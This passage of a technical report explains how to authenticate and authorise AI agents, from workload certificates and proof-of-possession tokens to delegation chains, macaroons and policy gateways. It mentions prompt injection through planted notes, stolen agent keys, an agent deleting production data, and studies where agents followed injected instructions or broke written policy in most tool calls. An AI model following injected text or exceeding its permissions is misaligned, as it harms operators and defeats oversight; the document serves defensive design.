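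SPIFFE identifies the running process, but often not the individual copy. If the operator runs 50 copies of the router agent under one rule, all 50 get the same name, although their keys and certificates differ. A shared name is enough for a policy such as "netops-agent may read counters", but the operator can tell which copy changed link A at 02:14 only if the gateway also records the certificate's serial number or each task gets a separate name.

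The same ambiguity exists in OAuth. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session at IETF 127, a meeting of the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. The standards community has often been imprecise about this. The question is more pressing when agents create other agents, because a service may then receive requests from a program that did not exist a minute earlier. Booth and colleagues likewise ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for one task. The router operator probably needs both a lasting name for writing rules and a separate identifier for each run in the logs.

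### Why a copied token fails under DPoP

Mutual TLS establishes who opened the connection, but the permission to change a router often arrives separately, in an OAuth access token. Many of these are bearer tokens, which anyone who obtains them can use. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023, ties the token to a private key that the caller never sends.

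The agent's software first creates a key pair and uses it to sign its request for a token. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the token that it issues. For each later request, the software creates and signs a new proof, a short message that contains:

- the public key;
- the method and address of the request, such as "update" and the address of router 7's settings;
- the time and a unique identifier;
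- a hash of the access token;
- a random value supplied by the gateway, if the gateway demands one.

The gateway verifies the signature using the public key in the proof. It also checks that the method and address match the actual request, that the time is recent and that it has not seen the identifier before. Two further comparisons connect the proof to the token:

H(public key in the proof) = key hash in the token

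H(token received) = token hash in the proof

A thief who has copied only the token must also supply a proof. If the thief signs one with a new key, the first comparison fails. If the thief reuses one of the agent's old proofs, the gateway finds a repeated identifier or an old time. Changing the time or address in that proof invalidates its signature. According to NIST's post, DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft, for both people and programs.

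The proof does not cover the body of the request. In the router example, the address identifies router 7, but the body contains the link and its new cost. A malicious program between the agent and the gateway, such as a compromised load balancer, could replace "link A" with "link B" and pass on the genuine proof. Preventing this requires a signature over the command itself.

DPoP also fails if the thief can use the private key. An intruder running code on the agent's machine can have proofs signed there, even if a security chip prevents anyone from copying the key. The intruder can also date proofs in the future and use them later from another machine, so a gateway may require proofs to include a fresh random value that it supplies. Tying the tokens stolen from Drift to keys would have stopped the theft only if Drift had kept those keys where the intruder could not reach them.

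### What attestation proves

SPIRE's helper relies on the operating system's answers about a process, and an attacker who controls the operating system can falsify them. Attestation gives stronger evidence of what is running. In a common design, a security chip contains a register, *r*, that software cannot set directly. The register starts at zero when the machine is switched on. Before any component runs, the software already running computes its hash, and the chip updates the register:

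*r*<sub>new</sub> = H(*r*<sub>old</sub> ‖ H(component))

The symbol ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value of *r* depends on every component and on their order, so changing a single file changes it. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with *r*. If the signature is valid and *r* equals the value the operator expects, the machine has loaded the approved software. SPIRE can require this evidence before it gives a machine's programs any identity.

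For the router agent, this would detect a modified runtime, such as one where an intruder had removed a check on outgoing commands. It would not detect a flaw in the approved version or an attacker who took over the process after it loaded.

Attestation also doesn't show what the model will do. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". Even if the operator attests the runtime, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the standing instructions, and every hash is correct, a planted note about link B can still lead the agent to move everything to the faulty link. The note arrives after the measurement and changes none of the hashes.

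The operator could extend the measurement to all the text the agent has read. This would help investigators later, but the gateway could not use a hash of the text to check whether the resulting decision was sound. It would need to examine the proposed command.

Attestation covers even less when the model runs on another company's servers, as it often does. The operator can then attest its own runtime but not the model that produces the tool calls. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, is no substitute because it offers no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

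### Keeping the secret away from the model

Many services do not support certificates or DPoP and still expect a password or an API key. An agent that holds such a secret can leak it, because the secret may end up in the text the model reads and repeats. A *credential broker* keeps the secret outside the agent and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests.

Suppose the router agent needs fault history from an old ticketing system that accepts only an API key. The agent sends its request to the broker without a key. The broker authenticates the agent by its SPIFFE certificate, checks that "netops-agent" may read tickets, adds the key and forwards the request. It then removes any copy of the key from the reply and passes the rest to the agent. The model has no credentials, so a prompt injection cannot make it print them.

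A broker would have limited the damage from the key theft at METR. The outsider could have misused the agent only while the page was open, and could not have taken a key that worked for three weeks. A broker would also have let PocketOS keep its domain token out of the file where the agent found it.

A store that gives secrets to the agent protects them less than a broker does. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secrets store, added built-in SPIFFE authentication in version 1.21, according to Otsuka and colleagues. This lets a program collect a secret without first needing a password. But once the agent's process has the secret, a tool that runs commands may be able to read it from memory or print it in an error message. A broker avoids this as long as it runs under a separate account or on a separate machine.

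The broker must also control where each secret goes. If the agent could choose any destination, an attacker could direct it to a server they control, and the broker would attach the real key to the request. Engineers therefore tie each secret to a fixed list of addresses and stop the broker from following redirects to other sites. They should also block any direct route from the agent to the service. Otherwise, an agent that found another key could use it without going through the broker.

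Even then, the broker will add a valid key to a harmful request if its rules allow the request, so it protects the key but not the service that accepts it. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds many secrets in one place.

People can still expose a secret to the model by typing it into the conversation. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature allows requests to the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that these requests can be used to ask for passwords, and the protocol's specification warns against using them for sensitive information. If the router agent asks an engineer for an administrator's password and the engineer supplies it, the password becomes part of the model's input.

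### Revocation and the cost of a theft

None of these measures prevents every theft, so the operator also has to limit how long a stolen credential works. Suppose a thief can make *r* calls per second with a stolen credential. The credential has *L* seconds of life left, and the operator needs *D* seconds to detect the theft and revoke the credential. The number of calls open to the thief is:

*N* = *r* × min(*L*, *D*)

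Here "min" means the smaller of the two values. Suppose the router agent's gateway accepts one call per second. The table compares a 90-day key stolen with 80 days left and a 10-minute token stolen with six minutes left.

| Time to detect and revoke | Calls with the 90-day key | Calls with the 10-minute token |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 minutes | 120 | 120 |
| 3 days | 259,200 | 360 |
| 3 weeks | 1,814,400 | 360 |
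| Never | 6,912,000 | 360 |

A credential's short life makes no difference if the operator catches the thief within two minutes, but when detection takes three days, the thief gets 720 times as many calls from the key as from the short-lived credential. Slow detection is common enough for this to matter. METR's thief had three weeks, and Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft six days after the intruder copied its support cases.

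A stolen credential's remaining life depends on when it was stolen. If a credential with a total life of *T* is equally likely to be stolen at any moment, the thief can use it for an average of *D* − *D*²/(2*T*) when the detection time *D* is shorter than *T*, and *T*/2 otherwise. If detection takes three days, the average is 2.95 days for the 90-day key and five minutes for the 10-minute token. The key's average is almost the full detection time because a 90-day key rarely expires before the theft is detected.

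The number of calls made with a credential does not measure the harm they cause. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production data with one request, and the intruder at Cloudflare copied the support cases in just over three minutes. A 10-minute token would have allowed both. Short token lifetimes help most against thieves who need time to explore or who sell the credential. To guard against destructive commands, operators also need tight limits on what each token allows.

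The formula also assumes that the thief steals only once. An intruder who stays on the agent's machine can take each new token as it arrives, so *L* becomes the time until the operator removes the intruder. A thief can also keep getting new access tokens by stealing a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for them. Replacing a 90-day key with 10-minute tokens therefore achieves little if a 90-day refresh token is stored in the same file.

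Revocation is harder than the single symbol *D* suggests. Many services verify a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but the service will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Services can instead check every request with the issuer, which adds delay and fails if the issuer is down, or keep a regularly updated list of revoked tokens. SPIRE operators usually delete the rule so the agent cannot renew its certificate. The existing certificate may remain valid for up to an hour, and an open connection can last longer unless the gateway closes it.

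The operator also has to find every place where an agent has access. Removing the router agent's SPIFFE identity, for example, would not revoke an API key that somebody had created for it in the ticketing system. Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and suggest that SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, might help.

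Very short-lived tokens also make an agent depend on the server that issues them. Over 90 days of continuous work, an agent that replaces its token every 10 minutes needs 12,960 tokens instead of one key, and it loses access if the issuing server is unreachable for more than 10 minutes. For the router agent, a network fault can cut off that server just when the agent is needed to help repair the network. The operator could place issuing servers at several sites or keep a closely monitored emergency account for engineers, but that account would itself rely on a long-lived credential.

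### Whether the existing standards are enough

In its August post, NIST calls today's standards and best practices "the foundation" for future agent protocols. It says the essential tools already exist, including short-lived credentials and tokens that only one service will accept, although the standards will have to evolve. NIST based its argument partly on comments on the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that there were more than 600 formal responses and that they have shaped a planned demonstration project. In the August post, NIST also announced a sequel on the principles needed for durable designs, and it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) on 27 October.

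Others emphasise what is missing. A white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, lists the resources available for securing today's agents but describes access control for highly autonomous agents as an unsolved problem (South, 2025). In a reply to a separate NIST request, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have put in place. On that view, much of the problem is that organisations have not yet fully adopted the standards.

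The harsher critics say identity systems need a new design. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls OAuth and similar protocols "fundamentally inadequate" for agents that depend on one another and may exist only briefly. Otsuka and colleagues want to design agent identity from first principles. They argue that the human body provides a stable anchor for identity, which agents lack because their weights, instructions and credentials can all be changed or copied.

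Their own review of the standards gives weaker support to that conclusion. It rates SPIFFE and related work on workload identity as ready for production, and names authentication as the most mature part of the field. The serious gaps are in governance and in delegation through several agents. OAuth, for example, handles a single delegation well but not a chain of them. The review therefore supports new work on authority much more strongly than it supports replacing the methods by which a program proves its identity.

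Some critics propose *decentralised identifiers*, which no central provider assigns. The agent, or whoever sets it up, creates a key pair and publishes the public key under a new name in a shared registry, often a blockchain. Trusted issuers can then give the agent verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about it. To authenticate the agent, a verifier sends it a fresh random number, the agent signs the number together with its credential, and the verifier checks the agent's signature and the issuer's.

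Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, built such a system for agents that deal with strangers. They add a challenge about the agent's current state, such as its workload and the context it is working from, because an authenticated agent may still lie about what it can do. They cite an analysis of A2A, a protocol through which agents find and assign tasks to one another, in which the security company Trustwave showed that a malicious agent could attract most of the tasks by exaggerating its abilities, without faking its identity. In tests on Sepolia, a trial network for the Ethereum blockchain, they report delays on the order of seconds and blockchain fees below one US dollar.

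Those figures suggest that the scheme is practical for long-lived identifiers. But the security analysis assumes that whoever sets up the agent and whoever issues its credentials act correctly. A verifier still has to decide which issuers to trust, much as a gateway has to trust the SPIRE server. The router agent works inside one company, which already serves as the trusted issuer, so a blockchain would add little. Decentralised identifiers are more useful when two organisations have no provider in common.

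A commenter from the company Hushmesh raises a related objection under NIST's post, that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those of its operators and key management. When agents from several organisations work together, each participant has to trust all of those arrangements. Hushmesh proposes a new system of cryptographic identifiers that would let outsiders verify these dependencies. The company has worked on this problem for years and has an interest in the answer, but its description of the problem is sound, because a certificate from another company's SPIRE server is only as trustworthy as that company's rules for issuing it.

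Other critics accept the existing standards but deny that identity is the main problem. In a published reply to NIST titled *Identity Is Not Authority*, another commenter, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies, argues that a system should establish recognised authority for each consequential action before carrying it out, and should refuse if it cannot. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, likewise says that the identity layer now being built for agents will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it.

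NIST would largely agree, since its post also covers tightly limited permissions and delegation. The two sides differ mostly on where the remaining effort should go, and the router example supports the critics. With SPIFFE, mutual TLS and DPoP, the gateway can verify that a request came from the genuine network-operations agent, but it still can't judge whether to move traffic off link A. Without that identity, it couldn't apply any rule specific to the agent. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026), written for the password-management company 1Password, reasonably treats agent identity as a set of separate problems.

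Flanagan adds that a service can sometimes confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, and that this may be preferable. An agent's requests can reveal that the person using it has a medical condition or is looking for a new job. If the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, different services can combine their records to build a profile of that person. This concern is small for the router agent and much greater for a personal assistant that books travel and handles medical appointments.

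Booth and colleagues limit the first phase of NIST's project to businesses that control both their agents and the systems those agents use, and leave agents from untrusted sources for later. NIST acknowledges that consumer services may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially when users share their passwords. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of exploring authenticators for agents that would be tied to a user's identity. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, the US government has no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies.

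## Tying the agent's authority to a person

Suppose Ana, an engineer, asks the network-operations agent to stop the packet loss between two sites. The gateway can verify that the command comes from the genuine agent. It also needs evidence that the agent is working for Ana, because her permissions should limit what the agent does for her.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a user. Under *impersonation*, the agent presents a credential that identifies only Ana, so the gateway cannot distinguish its requests from hers. Under *delegation*, the credential identifies both Ana and the agent, so the gateway can check the permissions of both and record that the agent acted for Ana.

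Impersonation does not require a shared password. A server can issue an impersonation token that covers one service, expires within minutes or works only once. These limits reduce the damage if the token is stolen, but the log still shows only Ana. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, OpenID Foundation, October 2025) calls the result "a black hole for accountability and forensics". Agents that operate a web browser are harder to deal with. They work in Ana's logged-in session, so their actions appear to the website as hers, and checks that rely on separate tokens for each program don't apply.

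South and other researchers had already argued for delegation in January 2025, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with credentials that link a user, an agent and the permissions the user has granted.

People also need a way to specify what authority they are granting. Ana might write "fix the packet loss, but leave the firewalls alone", which a gateway cannot enforce as it stands. South suggests that an AI system translate such instructions into formal rules, which ordinary software then enforces even if the agent misunderstands Ana. Because Ana approves the plain-language instruction, a mistake in the translation could go unnoticed unless she also reads the rules.

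### Exchanging one token for another

The standard by Jones and colleagues, RFC 8693, describes how a program trades one token for another. For the router agent, the exchange could work as follows:

1. Ana logs in and gives the agent its task. The agent's software receives a token that identifies Ana and names "netops-agent" as a program that may act for her.
2. The agent traces the fault to link A on router 7. Its software then authenticates to the authorisation server and sends Ana's token, a token that identifies the agent, the name of the service it wants to call and the permission it wants.
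3. The server validates both tokens, checks that this agent may act for Ana, and applies the operator's policy.
4. The server issues a new token for the gateway, and the agent's software sends it with the command.

If the software sent only Ana's token in step 2, the result would be impersonation. The software also has to authenticate itself in that step, because otherwise someone who stole Ana's token could exchange it for tokens to other services.

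A simplified version of the new token has five fields:

| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | ana | The agent using its own permissions for someone who lacks them |
| Actor | netops-agent | The log recording the agent's change as Ana's |
| Audience | router-gateway | Another service accepting the token |
| Scope | change link costs on router 7 | The agent making other changes that Ana could make, such as restarting the router |
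| Expiry | 02:18 | Someone using a copy of the token later in the night |

The fields help only if the gateway checks them, and the standard leaves much of their use to the organisation. The authorisation server decides whether to name an actor, and each service defines its own scopes. The standard does not require the new token to carry less authority than the old one.

### Authority may only shrink

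An agent may pass part of its task to another agent, called a sub-agent. Designers generally want authority to stay the same or shrink at each step, so that nobody gains permissions by delegating. If *P*<sub>1</sub> is the set of actions open to the first person or program in the chain, *P*<sub>2</sub> the set open to the next, and so on, the permissions at the end are the intersection of all the sets:

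*P*<sub>effective</sub> = *P*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *P*<sub>n</sub>

Suppose the router agent diagnoses the fault and leaves the change to a sub-agent. Their permissions are:

- Ana: {read counters, change link costs, restart routers}
- Agent: {read counters, change link costs, read tickets}
- Sub-agent: {change link costs, restart routers}

Ana and the agent share two permissions, to read counters and to change link costs. The sub-agent may not read counters, so the whole chain can only change link costs. The chain cannot restart routers, although both Ana and the sub-agent may do so, because the agent between them cannot pass on a permission it lacks.

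The rule also prevents the confused deputy problem, because the intersection contains only actions the requester is allowed to take. It would not stop the agent from following a planted note and raising the cost of the wrong link, since Ana and both agents are allowed to change link costs.

But the rule would be too strict if it applied to everything a program does. The compiler at Tymshare needed to write usage statistics to a directory that its users could not write to, and the router agent may have to store its own logs where Ana cannot edit them. For such work, the agent should use a separate token in its own name, and the software around the model should choose which token to use.

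Token exchange can record a chain of delegation, but it does not make the receiving service enforce the rule. The new token can list earlier actors inside the actor field, but Jones and colleagues call these entries "informational only" and forbid services to use them in access decisions. In the example, the gateway would base its decision on Ana, the sub-agent and the scope, and ignore the agent between them. If the scope were as broad as "manage routers", the gateway could therefore allow a restart. To prevent this, the authorisation server has to work out the intersection and write it into the scope.

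Several people are trying to fill this gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across token types. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for extending or validating a delegation path. It defines six ways to do so, which differ partly in how much of the chain each participant can see.

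### Transaction tokens

One way to enforce the rule is to have a central service issue every token. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes such a design for a single *trust domain*, a group of systems under the same security policies, such as the operator's own network. Each domain has one issuing service, which may run on several machines.

The program that receives Ana's request exchanges her access token for a transaction token. The service that issues this token signs it. The token contains Ana's identity, the purpose of the request, a unique transaction number and details that must stay the same while the request is processed. Each program that handles the request checks the token's signature, domain and expiry time, then passes it on unchanged. The token normally lasts minutes or less.

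The issuing service must not grant a wider scope than that of the token it received, and it must refuse the request if it cannot determine that scope. Plain token exchange lacks this safeguard.

The details fixed in the signed token can also protect the command from tampering. Suppose they include "router 7, link A, cost 1,000". A compromised program on the way to the gateway could change A to B in the command, but it could not alter the token to match. The gateway can detect the change if it compares the command with the token, whereas DPoP alone would not detect it.

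An agent complicates this because nobody knows that link A is at fault when Ana makes her request. The first token might therefore cover reading counters and changing link costs on several routers. After the diagnosis, the agent's software can ask the issuing service for a replacement that covers only link A. A replacement may add details or reduce the scope, but it must keep the same subject, domain and transaction number. Without a replacement, the authority stays the same for every program in the chain.

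A thief can reuse a copied transaction token during the token's short life. A receiving program can reject a transaction number it has already seen, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues note that this may be impractical when many copies of the program share no memory. Programs still need their own certificates, because a transaction token does not authenticate whoever presents it.

Two further proposals adapt the design. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds the actor field from token exchange, so that the token identifies both the agent and the person it serves. *Txn Challenge* (IETF, 2026) would let a service such as the gateway require a token bound to one approved operation before accepting a command.

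### Macaroons

A *macaroon* is a bearer token that its holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built it from a *message authentication code*, or MAC, a keyed hash that only someone with the secret key can compute. The gateway chooses a secret key *K* and gives the macaroon a public identifier, *id*. It then computes a chain of values, one for each restriction *c*:

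*s*<sub>0</sub> = MAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*<sub>i</sub> = MAC(*s*<sub>i−1</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>)

Each value in the chain is the key for the next. The macaroon contains the identifier, the full list of restrictions and only the last value.

Suppose the gateway gives the router agent a macaroon with the restrictions *c*<sub>1</sub> = "router 7" and *c*<sub>2</sub> = "change link costs", along with the value *s*<sub>2</sub>. Before passing the macaroon to the sub-agent, the agent's software adds *c*<sub>3</sub> = "link A only", computes *s*<sub>3</sub> = MAC(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *c*<sub>3</sub>) and replaces *s*<sub>2</sub> with *s*<sub>3</sub>.

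The sub-agent can add a fourth restriction in the same way, using *s*<sub>3</sub> as the key. To remove the third, it would have to present *s*<sub>2</sub>, which it never received and cannot feasibly work out from *s*<sub>3</sub>. Changing "link A" to "link B" would also fail, because the gateway recomputes the whole chain from *K* and compares the final value with the one presented. The gateway allows the command only if it satisfies every restriction, so adding a restriction cannot enlarge the set of permitted commands, as the intersection rule requires.

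A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service. For example, the gateway could accept the macaroon only together with a recent statement from the login service that Ana is still logged in.

A service needs *K* to verify a macaroon, and any service that has *K* can also forge one. Macaroons therefore suit a gateway that checks its own tokens better than a system in which many services check the same token. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key variant that avoids this problem. A macaroon also need not reveal who is using it or who added a restriction. This protects users' privacy, but an operator who wants Ana on record has to include her name.

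For the router agent, the choice between a transaction token service and macaroons depends partly on whether the fault cuts off the central service. The service gives the operator one place to apply policy and log each grant, but macaroons let the agent narrow a grant for a sub-agent even when packet loss has made the service unreachable. Either protection is lost if the agent gives the sub-agent its original, broader token.

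### Chains across organisations

If link A belongs to another company, that company's own systems have to test it. A transaction token is valid only within its own domain, so Tulshibagwale and colleagues refer to a separate IETF draft, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. In that draft, the operator's authorisation server gives the agent a token to present to the other company's server. That server then issues its own token, which preserves the identities of Ana and the agent.

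The other company still has to decide how far to trust the operator. It cannot see Ana's permissions in the operator's systems, so it cannot recompute the intersection. It can limit what the operator's users may request, but within those limits it relies on the operator to check Ana's authority correctly.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, current protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether someone validly granted its authority. If the test disconnects the other company's customers, a perfect token chain would help investigators trace the request to Ana, but a court might still have to decide whether her employer was liable. The paper proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation.

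### Agents that serve several people

OAuth assumes that a program acts for one person at a time. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salaries under the officer's permissions and may disclose them to colleagues who are not allowed to see them.

The router agent could make the same mistake in an incident channel that includes an outside contractor. Ana may read the router's full configuration, but the contractor may not. To be safe, the agent should post only what everyone in the channel may see, but South notes that no standard method exists for finding the permissions that all members share. This restriction can also make the agent much less useful when one person with little access joins, though the operator could have the agent send sensitive details to Ana privately.

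When someone asks the agent to act, the software around it should supply only the current requester's token, as with capabilities. But it may be hard to tell who the current requester is when the agent draws on a long conversation in which several people have each asked for part of a change.

### Work that continues after the person logs off

Four hours before her shift ends, Ana might ask the agent to watch link A for 48 hours and restore its cost to 10 if the errors stop. If the agent's authority depends on her login session, the agent cannot restore the cost after she logs out. If it instead holds a token valid for the full 48 hours, anyone who steals the token could use it until it expires.

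South argues that such work needs a lasting delegated identity for the agent, separate from Ana's session. The operator could store a record that Ana approved this task and issue a short-lived token only when the agent needs to act. The server could then check whether Ana still works there and still has permission to change link costs. It would also need a rule for what to do if either check fails, such as asking the engineer on duty to take over the task.

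An alarm can also start the agent without a request from anyone. The transaction token design lets a program start a transaction in its own name or on behalf of a chosen user, even if the statement identifying that user is unsigned. The issuing service must authenticate the program and decide whether to allow the request, but Ana may not have approved that particular task. Unless she agreed to it in advance, the record should name the agent as acting for itself.

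The agent can ask the person to approve unusual actions through Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an OpenID standard that sends the request to the person's own device. The agent can continue other work while it waits. Otsuka and colleagues object that this method cannot keep up with the number of actions agents take, so it suits occasional exceptions better than routine steps.

### Revoking authority that an agent has passed on

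Revoking Ana's token does not automatically revoke the tokens the agent obtained with it. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. The standard does not supply a way to pass a revocation on to the new token, but an organisation can add its own.

The delay can grow with the length of the chain. Suppose the server gives every new token a full 10 minutes without checking whether Ana's original grant is still valid. An administrator revokes that grant just after the agent obtains a token. Just before the token expires, the agent exchanges it for a sub-agent's token, and the sub-agent exchanges that one for a second sub-agent's token just before it expires. The authority can then last almost 30 minutes after the revocation. If no token could outlast the one it came from, the limit would be 10 minutes. Tulshibagwale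 and colleagues allow replacement tokens to last longer than the originals, but advise services to limit the number of such replacements.

Sources differ on how well macaroons handle revocation. Birgisson and colleagues say they work well with every common method, including short lifetimes and revocation lists. South considers revocation largely unsolved for chains of tokens that holders restrict offline. The difficulty depends on who verifies the token. Every macaroon derived from the router agent's original has the same identifier, so the gateway can block them all by rejecting that identifier. If many services verify tokens independently, as they can with a public-key design, the revocation has to reach each one. Requiring proof that the grant is still valid solves this, but then the token no longer works offline.

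South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. A grant for one change to link A would permit at most one change, however late the revocation arrives. The gateway would have to count the operations, and if several gateways accept the same grant, they would have to share the count.

### IETF drafts and the Model Context Protocol

RFC 8693 is a finished standard, but the newer work on chains is still in draft:

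| Draft | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tokens, by Tulshibagwale and colleagues | No. 11, 30 July 2026 | Working group has reached consensus; final write-up pending |
| Identity chaining across domains | No. 17, 19 July 2026 | Working-group draft |
| Agent fields for transaction tokens, by Raut | May 2026 | Individual proposal; this version expired on 23 November |
| Common format for actors, by McGuinness | April 2026 | Individual proposal; this version expired on 1 November |
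| Verifiable actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | June 2026 | Individual proposal; this version expires on 17 December |

IETF drafts expire after at most six months unless a new version replaces them, so expiry does not mean the IETF has rejected the idea. The documents closest to completion cover ordinary chains of programs, while those that add fields for agents are at an earlier stage.

The Model Context Protocol has developed faster. Its first design had no authentication. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the current version appeared on 28 July 2026, when developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

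Under the current specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the agent's client software uses OAuth 2.1 to request an access token on the user's behalf. The client must name the tool server it wants to reach, and that server must check that the token was issued for it. Suppose the router agent uses one tool server for old tickets and another for link costs. Without this check, an attacker who controlled the ticket server could send the token it received to the link-cost server and change a router's settings. The protection also requires an authorisation server that supports tokens limited to one destination.

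Because an agent may connect to many tool servers, its client may also deal with several authorisation servers, and a malicious one could try to impersonate another. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes new checks on which server issued a response and rules that tie a client's credentials to their issuer. Descope, which sells login software, sees most of the July changes to authorisation as additions to a largely unchanged approach. It reports that the revision is the first to officially include enterprise-managed authorisation, which lets a company control its employees' connections centrally.

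These rules cover the connection between the agent's client and the tool server. The tool server must then get access to the router gateway, and in October 2025 South found that developers often built their own ways to do this. If the tool server uses one powerful account for every request, the gateway cannot identify Ana or the agent, and the tool server can become a confused deputy. The tool server could instead exchange the token it received for one that names both Ana and the agent and works only at the gateway.

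## Checking every action against a policy

A token that names both Ana and the network-operations agent establishes who is requesting a change to the router. The operator still has to decide which changes to allow and write rules precise enough for software to apply to every tool call.

### Roles, attributes and capabilities

Suppose that at 02:14 the agent, working for Ana, asks the gateway to raise the cost of link A on router 7 from 10 to 1,000. Operators have three main ways to decide whether to allow such a request.

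In *role-based access control*, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and gives each principal one or more roles. The gateway finds that the agent has the role "network operator" and that network operators may change link costs, so it allows the request. It would also let the agent raise the cost of link B, or of any link on any other router, even when nothing was wrong. Narrower roles help only up to a point. On a network with 2,000 routers and three kinds of change, having a separate role for each combination of router and change would take 6,000 roles, and none of them could limit changes to the time when an incident is open. NIST expects broad role-based permissions to become more of a problem with agents, because an agent can try many ways to reach a goal very quickly.

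In *attribute-based access control*, as Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues define it for NIST, the decision depends on attributes of the requester, the resource and the operation, and sometimes on current conditions. The operator could write this rule:

Allow netops-agent to change a link's cost when:

- it is acting for an engineer who is on duty;
- an incident is open for that link;
- the new cost is between 1 and 2,000;
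- the link that would take over the traffic is not under maintenance.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives a similar rule for an agent that pays invoices. The agent must be working for an accounts analyst, the amount must be 5,000 or less, the supplier must be on an approved list and the risk score must be below 70. Such rules are only as reliable as the attributes they check. If nobody has updated the maintenance calendar, the gateway will allow traffic onto a link that engineers are about to unplug. Anyone who can open an incident record can satisfy one of the router rule's conditions.

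*Capability-based access control* applies Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy by having the agent present a token that itself authorises a specific operation. The system in *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues such a token for each approved tool call. Each token covers one agent, action, resource, declared purpose and session. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The router agent would get a token to change the cost of link A on router 7, and could not use it for link B. Issuing and verifying a token each took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds.

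The three methods work well together because a system that uses capabilities still needs a way to decide whether to issue them. It can use roles to set rough limits and attributes to decide each case, then issue a capability to convey the decision to the gateway.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8, and each denied or abnormal call multiplies it by 0.7. Three such calls in a row bring it down to 0.274, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system withdraws all the agent's capabilities and isolates it. This contains a hijacked agent, but it also lets anyone who can provoke three denied calls disable the router agent during an outage.

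### The path of one request

Whichever model the operator chooses, the gateway holds each tool call until the policy decision point returns a decision. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation (2026), lets gateways and decision points from different suppliers exchange queries and decisions. According to Nordic APIs' *AuthZEN*, a query can describe the requester, the action, the resource and the context. The decision point looks up any facts it lacks, such as the maintenance calendar, and applies the rules. It denies any request that no rule allows. Its decision can also include a further requirement, such as stronger authentication. The gateway then enforces the decision, notifies the agent of any denial and records the outcome.

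If the decision point does not respond, the gateway must either deny the request or let it through unchecked. The Coalition for Secure AI requires gateways for highly capable agents to deny the request and to have a safe fallback, such as handing the task to a person. For the router agent, denying a request could leave traffic on the faulty link for longer, but that is usually better than letting an unchecked command reach the router.

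Both reads and writes need this check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats both as actions that need authorisation, although their consequences differ. An agent with unlimited permission to query devices could map the whole network without changing anything.

The check also has to happen outside the model. Pirch and colleagues point out that security instructions in an agent's text files only guide the model, so later text can override them. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models that had to manage their own privileges. Carefully crafted attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases when the agent chose its steps one at a time, and in 79.05% when it made a plan first. The more capable models tended to do worse, because they followed the injected instructions more skilfully.

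Models also break rules when nobody attacks them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a model with 26 billion parameters an airline's written policy and had it serve simulated customers. Of the tool calls that changed something, 66.3% broke the policy, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation. Checking each call with a gate outside the model lowered the rate to 2.6% on the strict reading. On a set of retail tasks, the gate cut violations from 30.8% to 6.9%. Stronger models may follow instructions better than this small one, but the gate takes only microseconds to decide.

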